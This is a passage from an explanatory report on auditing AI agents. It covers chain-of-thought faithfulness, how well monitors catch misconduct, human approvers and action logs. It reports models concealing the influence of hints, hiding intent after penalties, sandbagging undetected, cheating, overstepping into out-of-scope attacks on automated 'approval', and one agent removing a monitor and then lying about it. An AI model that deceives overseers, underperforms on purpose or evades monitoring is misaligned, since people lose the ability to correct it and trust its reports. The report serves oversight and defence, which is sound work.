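| Someone got this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

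Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint, while the other method needed only a single keyword. A model that mentions the professor but argues for his answer on other grounds can therefore pass the keyword check and fail Sonnet 4's. Anyone who quotes a faithfulness rate to an auditor should also say what the researchers counted.

Hints about an earlier answer had one of the two lowest rates under both methods. An invoice agent routinely encounters this kind of influence, for instance when its records show that it paid the same supplier last month. Models may be more likely to mention influences that look improper. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints on logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

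Many deployers keep only what the agent tells its users, and that text often omits influences that appear in the chain of thought. Young's *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compares the chain of thought with the visible answer in 10,506 cases in which a model followed a hint. Keywords related to the hint appeared only in the chain of thought in 55.4% of cases, in both texts in 32.4%, in neither in 11.8%, and only in the answer in 0.5%. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, they appeared in 93% of the chains of thought and in none of the 819 visible answers.

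Keywords are a crude measure, because a word like "evaluation" can occur for other reasons and a paraphrase may contain no keyword. The prompts also asked the models only to select an answer, so an agent that has to explain its payments may disclose more. But the difference is large enough that a deployer should not treat the stated rationale as a substitute for the chain of thought.

Dhoot and colleagues tested more recent commercial models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each of the 11 models answered 60 science questions that it could normally get right. To correct for chance, the researchers measured how often each model chose the hinted answer when there was no hint. All 11 models chose that answer more often when given a simple hint. The rate at which they did so without mentioning the hint was 3 to 38 percentage points above the chance level, and was highest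 for GPT-5.5.

GPT-5.5 was moderately easy to sway with hints, but it concealed their influence more than any other model. Gemini 3 Flash followed hints most often and was about average at concealing their influence. A deployer therefore cannot assume that an agent that resists most manipulation will report the manipulation that succeeds.

### Influences that arrive through a tool

Most hint tests put the hint in the user's message, but an agent more often encounters outside influences in the e-mails, files and database records that it opens with its tools. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested whether the location matters in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*. They gave 15 open-weight models 5,000 prompts containing a cue about someone's preferences, such as whether the person was liberal or conservative, or an expert or a novice.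 The same cue appeared either in the user's message or in a tool result, and either as a plain summary or as raw material, such as e-mails or browser history, from which the model had to infer the preference.

They also used a stricter criterion than most. The chain of thought had to record a decision to adapt the answer to the preference, not just mention the preference. All 15 models met this criterion less often when the preference came through a tool, and less often when they had to infer it. Adapting the answer without recording the decision was 3 to 21 percentage points more common with tool results than with user messages.

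Instructing models to name their sources did not reliably reduce the difference in how openly they acknowledged the influence of tool results and user messages. When Gema and colleagues told models to attribute every relevant piece of information to its source and state how it had shaped the answer, the difference shrank for seven models and grew for four. For the three Qwen models, it shrank mainly because they became less open about influences in the user's message. Telling the models that a monitoring system would review their reasoning did not reliably help either. A deployer that adds either instruction should test its effect on its own agent before relying on it.

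The study involved political preferences rather than invoices, and the researchers inserted the tool calls themselves instead of letting the models choose them. But a fraudster's e-mail also reaches an invoice agent as the result of a tool call, often with the request only implied. If the agent opens an e-mail and its chain of thought does not mention it, the omission is only weak evidence that the e-mail had no effect.

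### Why an incomplete account can still be useful

Zaman and Srivastava object that the hint test confuses unfaithful reasoning with incomplete reasoning. Any written account has to leave out most of a model's computation. The test gives the same score to an incomplete account, which lists three real reasons but omits a fourth, and an unfaithful one, which lists three invented reasons.

The hint test, run on three small models, labelled at least 80% of the chains of thought unfaithful. Two other tests then checked whether the text in those same cases had affected the answer. The first replaced the whole chain of thought with three dots, and the text passed if the answer changed. In many settings more than 20% of the supposedly unfaithful texts passed, and in one setting 60% did. The second trained the model to forget a single written step and checked whether its answer changed even when it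 answered without writing anything. For one of the models, Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the texts that could be tested this way contained a step that mattered.

Zaman and Srivastava also had the models answer each question many times. They reasoned that if a model left out the hint only for brevity, it should mention the hint in some of its other attempts. With the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts mentioned it rose to almost 90% for Gemma-3-4B but stayed below 50% for the other two models. Repetition made little difference when the hint was in attached data or consisted of black squares beside an answer.

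An auditor who reruns a disputed payment can therefore check the new texts for factors that the original left out, and test any that turn up. Finding none proves little, as the results for attached data show.

They also found that a hint can affect the decision through the written steps without being mentioned in them. An e-mail that stresses urgency might lead the invoice agent to write several lines about late fees and then pay because of them. A reviewer would learn that late fees mattered, but not that someone had raised them in order to get paid. This supports Zaman and Srivastava's view that such text is not worthless, but in a fraud investigation, what the text leaves out may be the most important part.

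In response to the hint experiments, METR suggests treating the chain of thought as a scratchpad that the model uses for difficult work, not as a report to a reader. It therefore distinguishes strict faithfulness, which requires the model to acknowledge using the clue, from a relaxed version, which requires only that the text show every major step. In METR's example, the clue is "7 + 8 * 2". The model writes that in a dream it was supposed to multiply 8 and 2, then adds 7 and answers 23. The text gives a false source for the calculation but shows every step of it.

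METR gave three models mathematics problems that they could not solve, along with clues to the answers. Some clues were so complicated that the models could not use them without writing out their reasoning. In 21,272 runs with such clues, METR found only three in which the written reasoning plausibly neither showed the steps nor mentioned the clue. METR's detector recognised clue use in 99.3% of all cases, including many in which the model did not acknowledge using the clue.

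These are strong results, but METR had instructed the models to use the clues because they mostly ignored them otherwise. METR also limits its conclusion to behaviour that needs several steps of reasoning. It warns that simple behaviour, such as considering a protected characteristic when reviewing a résumé, may not appear in the written reasoning.

### Easy decisions and hard ones

Dhoot and colleagues obtained a similar result with hints that the models had to calculate. Silent following dropped to about the level of chance for most of the 11 models. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed many of these hints, but almost always disclosed that it had. The researchers cannot tell whether the other models failed to work out the hints or were less willing to use them once they had to do so in writing.

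The researchers also found that no task forces every model to write out its reasoning. For example, most models needed to do so to multiply large numbers, but Opus 4.8 hardly needed to. In their tests, the models often disclosed hints they could have used silently, which is encouraging. But the researchers caution that this openness seems to be a habit rather than a necessity, so training could remove it.

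Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested whether the written steps constrain the answer. They took a chain of thought that had led to a correct answer, put an error into one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. If the model still reached the correct answer, the altered step had not controlled it. With Gemma-2-9B, the error led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on easy mathematics problems, 22.3% on general knowledge questions and 40.9% on hard reasoning problems.

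The errors in the mathematics problems were wrong numbers, while those in the other two sets were misleading statements, so Jia and Mu also compared results for wrong numbers alone. Wrong numbers carried through in 3.9% of cases on the easy problems and in 64.5% on hard arithmetic. Two people who checked a random sample of the original cases put the three rates at 0%, 15% and 24%. These differences are smaller than those from the automatic labels, but the order is the same.

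The pattern also held for a Llama model. It was less regular for a small DeepSeek model trained to reason, which resisted most planted errors. All three have fewer than ten billion parameters, so commercial models may behave differently. The experiment also covers only one direction, because a model that ignores a planted error may still have described its own calculation accurately in the original text.

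Many of the factors an auditor asks about are simple. An agent can compare €9,800 with a limit of €10,000, react to a supplier's name or obey an instruction in an e-mail without a long calculation. The reassuring results apply least to such decisions. An agent that planned to split a large payment among several accounts over a month, without triggering any control, would probably have to write down some of the plan. The chain of thought is therefore likely to be better evidence of elaborate misconduct than of the reasons for a routine payment.

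### Training models to report their reasons

Training can make reasoning less open, but researchers have also tried using it to make reasoning more open. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, reward a model's chain of thought if a second model can use it to predict what the first would do in a slightly different case. For example, the first model answers a question that includes a professor's opinion. The second model reads the reasoning and predicts the answer the first would give without that opinion. If the opinion changed the answer, admitting this in the reasoning makes the prediction easier. If the opinion made no difference, a false admission would mislead the second model, so the method discourages that too.

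When the reasoning fails this test, the model rewrites it to state the influence, then trains on the successful versions and away from the failed ones. The method aims only to make the model report that it defers to professors, not to stop it from deferring.

Hase and Potts scored the training by how well a reader of the chain of thought could tell answers that a hint changed from those it did not. On tests with hints, the score rose by about 35 points. For more general changes to a question, such as asking about a different substance, prediction accuracy improved by only 2 points. The training also did not carry over to hints that argued against an answer. An invoice agent trained this way might report that an e-mail urged it to pay, but not that a note had discouraged it from asking a manager.

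*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes a related experiment in which a model solved arithmetic problems with planted hints, 75% of them correct. Under ordinary reward training, the model learned to follow the hints but rarely mentioned them. Changes to the training procedure made it mention them more often and follow fewer of the wrong ones. This is a narrow test, but the result suggests that a model can become more open about what influenced its answers without giving worse ones.

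Zaman and Srivastava warn that developers who train for this purpose may teach models to mention hints instead of reflecting what decided the answer. Hase and Potts's method partly addresses this, because it rewards accurate predictions rather than a particular phrase, and they tested it partly on kinds of hint absent from the model's training. But it still rewards the model for what it writes in its reasoning, which OpenAI says it aims not to do. A deployer that receives a high faithfulness score from a provider should ask whether the provider trained the model on similar tests.

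### What an auditor may infer

When an agent gives a reason that fits its action, the auditor can use it as a lead to check. If the invoice agent wrote that the supplier had confirmed its new bank details, there should be a message or call record. If there isn't, the justification is false. If the record exists, the auditor can rerun the case without it. If the agent still pays, it did not need the confirmation, and its stated reason was at best one of several. Even if the reason passes both checks, the agent may have left out another factor.

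An agent's written admission of a problem deserves more weight than its reassurance that nothing is wrong. If the agent wrote that an e-mail had told it to skip the approval and that it would do so, that is good evidence of a problem. The admission still needs support from other evidence, because a model can name an influence that had no effect on what it did.

When the text does not mention a factor that the auditor suspects, the inference depends on how much reasoning the model would have needed to act on it. Omission of a supplier's name or a short instruction in an e-mail is very weak evidence, because the model could act on either with little reasoning. If the auditor suspects a complicated scheme, finding no mention of it is some evidence that there was none, provided that the auditor has the full chain of thought and not a summary, and that someone has tested whether this version of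 the model could carry out such a scheme without writing. If there is no text, the auditor has to investigate the reasons by other means, such as repeated runs with altered inputs.

Sometimes the agent's action contradicts its text, as when it writes that it will ask a manager and then pays without asking. The payment record shows what happened. The contradiction shows that the written intention did not control the payment, but not that the agent meant to deceive anyone, since the models in Jia and Mu's experiment often continued as if a written step were not there. The auditor should check for the same mismatch in other cases handled by the same version of the agent. If it is common, the auditor should give little weight to the agent's other explanations, even those that match its actions.

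## Whether reviewers catch more when they read the reasoning

An agent that writes "I will skip the approval" reveals its plan even if the rest of its account is incomplete. Researchers therefore measure monitorability, a reviewer's ability to predict or detect such behaviour, separately from faithfulness. Monitorability depends on the reviewer and the records as well as the agent. It also varies by behaviour, so the same agent may be easy to monitor for unapproved payments but hard to monitor for careless checking.

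### How a monitor works and how researchers score it

A company that processes thousands of invoices cannot have people read every record, so a monitor usually reads them first. The monitor is a model or program that receives a record and a question, such as whether the agent avoided a required approval, and flags suspicious cases for a person. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the model, covers monitors with access to different parts of the record:

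- An action-only monitor reads the agent's inputs, tool calls, tool results and final output.
- A reasoning-only monitor reads the inputs and the chain of thought.
- A full-context monitor reads all of this.

To score a monitor, researchers need records for which they know whether a violation occurred. Recall is the share of violations the monitor flags, and the miss rate is the share it does not, so a recall of 81% means a miss rate of 19%. The false-alarm rate is the share of clean records it flags.

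Recall means little without the false-alarm rate, because a monitor that flags everything has perfect recall but saves reviewers no work. OpenAI's main score therefore multiplies recall by the share of clean records that the monitor does not flag. With a recall of 81% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the score is 0.81 × 0.95, or about 0.77. A monitor that flags everything or nothing scores zero.

OpenAI took most of its standard tests from a set that Guan and colleagues published in 2025. In some, the monitor has to detect whether a planted change, such as a hint, influenced the answer. In others, it has to identify the steps a model took on a problem with few possible solutions, or predict a property of the output, such as whether a program cheats on its tests. The hint experiments on faithfulness cover only part of what a monitor may have to find.

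### The case for reading the reasoning

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues set out the argument in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by about 40 researchers, including Pachocki. They argue that the text should be informative because models need it as a scratchpad for hard tasks and tend to write down their reasoning even when they don't need to. They call the opportunity to monitor this text fragile, because changes in training or design could weaken both the need and the tendency. They ask developers to measure monitorability and consider it when deciding whether to release a model.

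OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) had already reported that a second model could read reasoning models' chains of thought and flag cases in which the models subverted tests in coding tasks, deceived users or gave up on hard problems. The chains of thought often contained explicit phrases such as "Let's hack". A person could hardly have found the same problems by reading the work itself, which might exceed 10,000 lines of code.

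In the same research, OpenAI found that penalising models for writing down bad intentions led them to hide their intent, while most of the misbehaviour continued. An auditor who finds nothing suspicious in an agent's reasoning should ask the provider whether it ever rewarded or penalised the model for the content of its chain of thought during training.

In tests by Guan and colleagues, monitors that could read the chain of thought did substantially better than monitors that saw only the actions, and they generally did better still when the chain of thought was longer. Exame also mentions tests presented at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in which the reasoning text helped reveal problems that a monitor missed when given only the actions.

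Reading the reasoning is most useful when misconduct looks like an honest mistake. Suppose an agent asked to find duplicate invoices misses several. Its actions may look the same whether it made an error or underperformed on purpose (sandbagging). OpenAI says of its own monitoring that many highly destructive actions are incriminating enough without any reasoning, but that actions alone cannot show whether poor work was deliberate.

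Agents do not always write about their misconduct. The UK's AI Security Institute tested models for cheating, which it defines as pursuing a goal through unintended or unauthorised means. Every model tested attempted to cheat, and the models often did not reason about it in their chains of thought. A monitor that reads only the reasoning would miss those cases.

### What OpenAI measured in GPT-6 Astra

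Reading the reasoning can help less with a new model than it did with the one before. In OpenAI's tests that did not encourage evasion, a monitor that read only the chain of thought generally did worse with Astra than with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because Astra wrote less. At medium reasoning effort, Astra's chains of thought were much shorter, more of them were empty or nearly empty, and Astra scored lower in almost every test.

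Much, but not all, of the difference disappeared when OpenAI compared chains of thought of similar length. On health questions that included a patient's opinion, the opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the rationale in its reasoning looked independent of that opinion. Astra also remained harder to monitor in tests of destructive actions. A deployer might recover some of the lost evidence by running the agent at a higher reasoning setting, but would need to check this on its own cases.

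Action-only monitors did better with Astra than with Sol. Some of this gain was real, because in two tests Astra's final answers cited the planted influence more often. In another test, Astra scored higher only because it was worse at hiding a violation, and OpenAI says its intent to hide was no lower. In other tests, the difference came mainly from the monitor's mistakes on Sol's records. A monitorability score can therefore improve for reasons that have little to do with openness. Full-context monitoring, which OpenAI uses in practice, was generally less effective with Astra than with Sol.

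In a second group of tests, OpenAI told Astra to misbehave and, in most of them, to avoid detection. These tests measure Astra's ability to do this, not how often it would do so unprompted.

| What OpenAI told Astra to do | Did OpenAI tell it to evade the monitor? | Monitor that read only the reasoning | Monitor that read the reasoning and the actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack a decoy storage system | No, and it did not mention a monitor | Caught every successful attack | Caught every successful attack |
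| Attack a decoy storage system | No, but it mentioned a monitor | Caught substantially fewer | Caught every successful attack |
| Sabotage a copy of OpenAI's services | Yes | Missed far more than with Sol | A specialised monitor missed almost none |
| Underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge | Yes | Caught under 11% (nearly 100% with Sol) | OpenAI's general monitor caught almost none |
| Underperform on coding tasks | Yes | Caught none | OpenAI's general monitor caught 2.1% |
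| Solve a hard maths problem covertly during coding work | Yes | Did not let a solved problem pass unnoticed | Always caught it |

The second row is the exception to the pattern because OpenAI had told Astra to carry out the attack but not to hide it. A message that mentioned a monitor of its reasoning made Astra write substantially less. This suggests that a deployer who adds a similar line to an agent's instructions to deter misconduct could end up with less reasoning to read. An agent that has not been told to attack anything may react differently.

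Sandbagging was the hardest behavior to catch. When OpenAI had both models underperform on the knowledge test, their accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. Even with the full record, the general monitor caught almost none of this in either model, including when OpenAI had not told the model to hide it. On the coding tasks, it caught less than half of Astra's underperformance when Astra had not been told to hide it. OpenAI concludes that it probably could not catch covert sandbagging reliably. Deployers have the same problem with an agent that performs checks, since a wrong "no duplicates found" looks like any other wrong answer.

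The test with hidden maths problems gave the most reassuring result. OpenAI chose problems that Astra needed between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens (words or word fragments) to solve, and found no sign that it could conceal that much reasoning inside unrelated text. This agrees with the earlier finding that complicated behaviour tends to leave written traces. However, the monitor was looking specifically for irrelevant mathematics, which stands out in a coding task. An agent planning a fraud would need to work out dates, amounts and account balances, but these belong in an invoice agent's reasoning anyway, so it could write them out without stating their purpose.

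### More control over the text and less need for it

OpenAI measures controllability with the CoT-Control test, which pairs ordinary questions with an instruction about the chain of thought, such as to use only lower-case letters or avoid certain words. In an earlier study, OpenAI found that larger models had more control over their chain of thought, but that control decreased with longer reasoning and further training. OpenAI judged that controllability was unlikely to pose a major risk to monitoring at the time.

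Astra made that judgement out of date within the year. Its score on this test jumped to 60.9%, and, unlike in the earlier pattern, control increased during reinforcement learning. OpenAI is fairly confident that it did not put significant direct pressure on the reasoning text in training, and it does not attribute the change to Astra's architecture. It found that control rose together with the ability to do tasks without written reasoning, but it is still investigating the cause.

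AISI ran its own tests for the system card, and the results point in the same direction. Astra followed instructions about its reasoning in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for Sol. AISI also estimated that, without writing anything down, Astra can solve half of the maths problems that take a human 30.9 minutes, while Sol can solve half of those that take 3.6 minutes. It cautions that Astra's figure may be too high if the model saw some of the problems in training. AISI did not test whether Astra evades monitors, and makes no claim about its overall monitorability.

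AISI found that the interface customers use to access Astra did not supply reasoning summaries consistently. On long simulated cyber tasks, up to 80% of them were missing. A deployer whose monitor relies on summaries should count how many it receives before calling the monitor a control. If four in five are missing, the monitor is for most purposes reading actions alone.

OpenAI's main reassurance is that Astra behaves better than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misconduct as Sol did. The improvement may be real, and other OpenAI tests also suggest it. But a monitor that catches less also raises fewer flags, so the flag count alone cannot show whether Astra behaved better or the monitor missed more. The same caution applies when an auditor sees fewer alerts after an agent is upgraded.

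In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra evaded chain-of-thought monitoring better than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, according to its system card as quoted by thezvi. Monitors that saw both the reasoning and the actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

### When adding the reasoning made a monitor worse

In an AISI test that Exame reported in November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed records as the monitor from a security simulation in which GPT-6 Astra had committed violations. It missed 19% of the violations with the action record and 51% when AISI added the full chain of thought. This finding complicates the earlier results, which suggest giving the monitor everything available.

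The 32-point difference is not reliable as a general rate. The simulation involved no real systems, and according to Exame, OpenAI's system card omits the number of records compared. If the monitor reviewed the same records both times, the two percentages could come from as few as 37 records, with 7 misses and then 19. Even with a sample that small, chance alone would rarely produce such a large difference, but the true difference could be anywhere from roughly 12 to 53 points.

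Exame reports only the misses, but the false-alarm rates matter too. A monitor that had become more lenient would miss more violations but also flag fewer clean records for review. That might still be a bad trade, but it would be a different problem from becoming worse at telling violations from clean records, and a deployer could correct it by lowering the threshold for a flag.

OpenAI's system card also gives no reason for the drop, Exame reports. AISI points to the risk of correlated failures, in which models from the same family may have similar blind spots. A blind spot about actions cannot fully explain the drop, since the same monitor would have had it when it missed only 19%. The shared weakness would have to involve the text. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra may accept a justification because it would have written the same one. A monitor from another provider would be the obvious comparison,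 but OpenAI's temporary restriction on who could process the full reasoning stood in the way.

A simpler possibility is that a good explanation persuades a reader whether or not it matches what the agent did. A payment just below the approval limit looks suspicious in a log, but less so if the agent explains that it was for a partial delivery. A monitor that does not check the delivery cannot detect that the explanation is false. OpenAI's specialised sabotage monitor may have avoided this problem because it was set up to look for particular actions, so the agent's justification for them mattered less. This is an inference from the design of the tests, and neither organisation has confirmed it.

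A deployer can run the monitor once on the actions alone and once on the actions with the reasoning, and send a case to a person if either run flags it. Adding the reasoning then cannot raise the miss rate, because any violation flagged from the actions alone still goes to a person. The drawback is more false alarms. If each run wrongly flags 5% of clean records, the two together may wrongly flag up to 10%. The actions-only record also has to exclude all of the agent's own explanations, including those in its final message.

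### What a miss rate means for the records nobody opens

Most records never reach a person, so an auditor wants to know how many violations remain among the unflagged ones. This depends on how common violations are. Assume that an invoice agent produces 10,000 payment records, that 2% of them contain a violation, and that the monitor flags 5% of the clean ones. All three numbers are invented for illustration, and the miss rates are those from AISI's test:

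| | Miss rate of 19% | Miss rate of 51% |
|---|---|---|
| Violations flagged | 162 | 98 |
| Violations missed | 38 | 102 |
| Clean records flagged | 490 | 490 |
| Unflagged records in total | 9,348 | 9,412 |
| Share of unflagged records that hide a violation | 0.4% | 1.1% |
| Share of flagged records that contain a violation | 25% | 17% |

An unflagged record is very likely to be clean with either monitor, mostly because violations were rare. A record picked at random had a 2% chance of containing one. The weaker monitor lowers that to 1.1% for unflagged records, a reduction of a little under half, and leaves 102 improper payments unreviewed. If 10% of records contained violations, about 2.2% of unflagged records would contain one with the stronger monitor and about 5.6% with the weaker.

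A company rarely knows its true share of violations, so it should have people check a random sample of unflagged records. In the example, they would need to check about 740 records to have a 95% chance of finding at least one violation at the lower miss rate, or about 275 at the higher rate. Finding no violations in a sample of 50 would be weak evidence that the monitor works.

Three out of four flags from the better monitor are false alarms, as are five out of six from the weaker one. Reviewers who keep opening clean cases may start to dismiss flags without reading them, and the monitor's own statistics do not include the problems they miss as a result.

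### Human approvers and the agent's own summary

Many deployers rely on a person to approve an action before the agent takes it. The approver usually sees a short request, such as "Pay €9,800 to this supplier; the invoice matches the order and the new bank details are confirmed." This is the agent's stated rationale, and it may be all the approver reads.

Experiments with people suggest that such explanations can make reviewers more likely to approve an AI's answers without making them better at judging those answers. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) had people judge the sentiment of reviews and answer law-school admission questions with help from an AI system about as accurate as they were. The help improved their results, but adding explanations did not improve them further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the system's recommendation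 whether it was right or wrong. Researchers call accepting wrong recommendations over-reliance.

Explanations can reduce over-reliance when they make an answer easier to check. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) asked participants to solve mazes with a simulated AI assistant. In difficult mazes, where the assistant's answer was hard to check unaided, participants accepted fewer wrong answers when an explanation made checking easier. The researchers argue that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit, so over-reliance is partly a choice that a company can influence.

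These two results are consistent. An explanation that points to evidence, such as the record of a call to the supplier, makes checking easier, while a bare statement that someone confirmed the details gives the approver a reason to stop checking. Neither experiment involved an agent asking permission to act. Approvers at work also have deadlines and a queue of requests, which probably makes careful checking less common than in a study.

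There is also direct evidence that agents misreport their work. AISI found that models did not reliably admit to cheating when asked. According to thezvi, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when describing their work. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra agent removed monitor, then lied*, citing a report by The Verge, describes an incident inside OpenAI in which a user asked GPT-6 Astra whether it had removed a monitoring component from the user's code, and it falsely answered that it had not. An approver who saw only that answer would have had no reason to object.

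An agent may also act on approval that no person gave. AISI tested Astra in simulated cyberattacks with OpenAI's protective filters switched off, and Astra often asked for permission before an attack outside the scope of its task. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement. Astra sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). A deployer's software should therefore hold the action until an identified person has approved that specific action, rather than leave the agent to interpret a reply.

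For the €9,800 payment, the approval screen should take the invoice, the order and the history of the supplier's bank details directly from the company's systems. It would then show the change made to those details the day before, even if the agent left it out. The approver could also record a first decision before seeing the agent's summary. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested designs of this kind and found that they reduced over-reliance compared with only showing explanations, although participants liked them less. A company can test its approvers the way it tests a monitor, by adding a few requests it knows are improper and counting how many they approve.

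## What a record of the agent's actions can prove

An agent's explanation can mislead a monitor or an approver, but its actions leave evidence that does not depend on the explanation. The software that carries out the agent's tool calls can keep an action log, which records each call as it happens, with its inputs, its result and any approval. Auditors can use this log to settle many questions about what the agent did and whether it followed the rules, if the log was set up beforehand to record the right details.

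### What an action log contains

An agent works in steps, and a good log has an entry for each. For the €9,800 payment, the entry might look like this (all the values are invented):

| Field | Sample value |
|---|---|
| Time | 15 September 2026, 10:42:07 |
| Agent and owner | Invoice agent 3.2; the head of accounts payable owns it |
| Acting for | A. Keller, who started the weekly payment run |
| Model and prompt | Model version of 1 September; prompt version 18 |
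| Data retrieved | Invoice 2207, order 1184, one e-mail, and the supplier's record, with new bank details from 14 September |
| Tool call | Pay €9,800 to the account ending in 4471 for invoice 2207 |
| Policy check | Approval limit of €10,000 (policy version 5): passed |
| Approval | None required |
| Attempt | Second; the bank's system did not answer the first, at 10:41 |
| Hand-off | A separate matching agent compared the invoice with the order at 10:39 |
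| Result | The bank accepted the payment, reference 88310 |

An auditor can check the amount, account and time against the bank's statement. The bank may have carried out the first attempt even though its response never arrived, in which case the company paid twice. The policy check covered the amount but not the new bank details. If a company rule requires a phone call to the supplier after such a change, this entry has no field for recording it.

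Most of the log entry comes from software outside the model, so a false explanation by the agent would not affect that part. But the entry also includes any text the model writes into a tool call, and that text can be false. If the model fills in a payment form's comment field with "new bank details confirmed by phone", the log proves that the model wrote those words, but not that anyone confirmed the details by phone.

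Similarly, the list of retrieved data shows that the model received the new bank details before the payment, but not whether the model would have acted differently without them.

The auditor needs the model and prompt versions to rerun the case and to find out whether an error began with an upgrade. *Agentic Service-Oriented Computing* (Beheshti, Chang and colleagues, 2026) says that developers often build agents as isolated prototypes, without version control or monitoring. Without version numbers, the auditor cannot tell from the log which version made a payment.

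The hand-off matters because the paying agent may have relied on another agent's mistake. If the matching agent compared the invoice with the wrong order, but the entry names only the paying agent, investigators would look for the error in the wrong agent.

### Standards and guidance for logs

A company with agents from several vendors needs a common format to combine their records. One widely used format is OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does. In a survey of 1,363 engineers and technology leaders, Grafana Labs (2026) found that 50% used it for traces and 48% for logs, though these figures are for software in general, not specifically for agents.

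In OpenTelemetry, a span records one operation, and the spans from one run form a trace. One span can contain others, so an auditor can see which run a payment belonged to. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* define spans for creating an agent, invoking an agent or a workflow, and executing a tool. A company that wants to record policy checks and approvals may have to add its own fields.

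The conventions for agents are still under development. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists changes to the AI conventions in every release from 1.37 to 1.41. In release 1.37, for example, the field "gen_ai.system" became "gen_ai.provider.name". An auditor who searches a year of records for the new name would miss every entry that uses the old one.

A record can also follow the format and still be of little use, because it may not identify the agent. According to Axiom, which sells software for storing such records, the fields for the agent's identifier, its name and the conversation are required only "when available".

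ISACA focuses on what a company should be able to prove. In its example, an internal assistant correctly answers a question about executive pay from someone who had no right to see the data. A log of the question and the answer would show nothing wrong, and ISACA calls such a log a transcript rather than an audit trail. To find the fault, an auditor has to know who asked, what data the assistant retrieved, whether that person had a right to see it, which safeguards were running, and which versions of the model, settings and data were in use. ISACA adds that this does not require fully understanding how the model works.

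FINOS's *Agent Decision Audit and Explainability*, guidance from an organisation for open-source software in finance, matches the amount of logging to the risk. It has four tiers:

- **Tier 0** keeps almost no record of the agent's work. It is for low-stakes uses in which a person checks the output and a data leak would be worse than a missing audit trail.
- **Tier 1** records data, prompts, tool calls and outcomes, so the company can reproduce what happened without knowing why.
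- **Tier 2** also has the agent write out its reasoning before each tool call. It is for regulated activities and decisions that affect customers.
- **Tier 3** adds the full context of each decision, protection against tampering and real-time monitoring. It is for uses such as high-risk financial transactions.

FINOS states that a company cannot fully reach Tier 3 with a model whose provider hides its reasoning, and that the company should document this limitation. Even full access to the reasoning would solve only part of the problem, because written reasoning often omits simple influences on a decision. A deployer with a limited budget should make sure it has the Tier 1 fields, which are largely under its own control, before it pays for extra reasoning text.

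### What an audit verdict needs

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, set out more formally what a log has to support. They argue that a defensible verdict on an agent's action has five parts, which they write as V = (s, c, ν, r, σ). These are the action, its context, whether it complied with a stated policy, who or what was responsible, and what protects the record against alteration. Each part corresponds to a dimension of auditability:

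| Dimension | Auditor's question | Examples of measures |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | Share of relevant actions in the record; share of the necessary fields for each |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Share of the run's phases in the record |
| Policy checkability | Did the action comply? | Share of rules that an auditor can decide from the record |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | Share of actions with a complete chain back to whoever started the task |
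| Evidence integrity | Is the record trustworthy? | Level of protection, from none to digital signatures |

Recoverability needs two measures, coverage and fidelity, because a log can list every action and still omit the details. Suppose an agent makes 100 payments and the log lists them all, but records only two of the eight fields that an auditor needs for each one. The log's coverage is 100%, but its fidelity is 25%. The auditor knows that 100 payments took place but can reconstruct very little about them.

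Lifecycle coverage means recording the steps around an action. In the paper's example, an agent tries to send an e-mail and a policy check blocks it. The agent then changes the text, and a person approves the second version. If the log contains only the final e-mail, an auditor cannot tell whether the agent did the task normally or worked around the block.

A log that covers nine of ten phases may be missing one step or a thousand, so Nian and colleagues also measure how much is missing. They have not solved the problem of telling whether a missing phase never took place or nobody recorded it. Recording the start and end of each phase would help. For example, "approval step started; no approval received" is much better evidence than no entry.

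If a rule does not depend on an agent's reasons, an auditor can fully judge whether the agent followed it without knowing those reasons. That verdict does not cover why the agent acted as it did or how it would behave in new cases.

### How one missing field makes a rule undecidable

Nian and colleagues apply their framework to structural rules, which a program can check from recorded fields, such as "a manager must approve any payment above €10,000 before it goes out". A check has three possible results: the agent complied, it violated the rule, or the rule is undecidable from the record. The researchers prove that if a rule requires a field that is missing from the log for every relevant step, the result is always "undecidable". They admit that this result is not deep, but it has large practical consequences.

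Take a payment of €14,000. To decide whether the agent followed the approval rule, an auditor needs five facts:

1. the amount of the payment
2. the time of the payment
3. who approved it
4. which payment that person approved
5. the time of the approval

Suppose an agent may pay an invoice only after a manager approves it. The log shows that the agent paid €14,000 for invoice 2231 at 10:42 and that a named manager approved the invoice, but not when. The agent complied if the manager approved it at 10:30, but broke the rule if the manager approved it at 16:00 to complete the file. The log entries would be the same in both cases, so no analysis of the log can distinguish them.

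Recording more payments in the same way does not let an auditor check the rule. If the company made 3,000 payments above the limit that year, the auditor cannot tell from the log whether any of them complied. If 4 of the company's 20 structural rules depend on the time of approval, the auditor can check at most 16 of the 20, or 80%, from the log.

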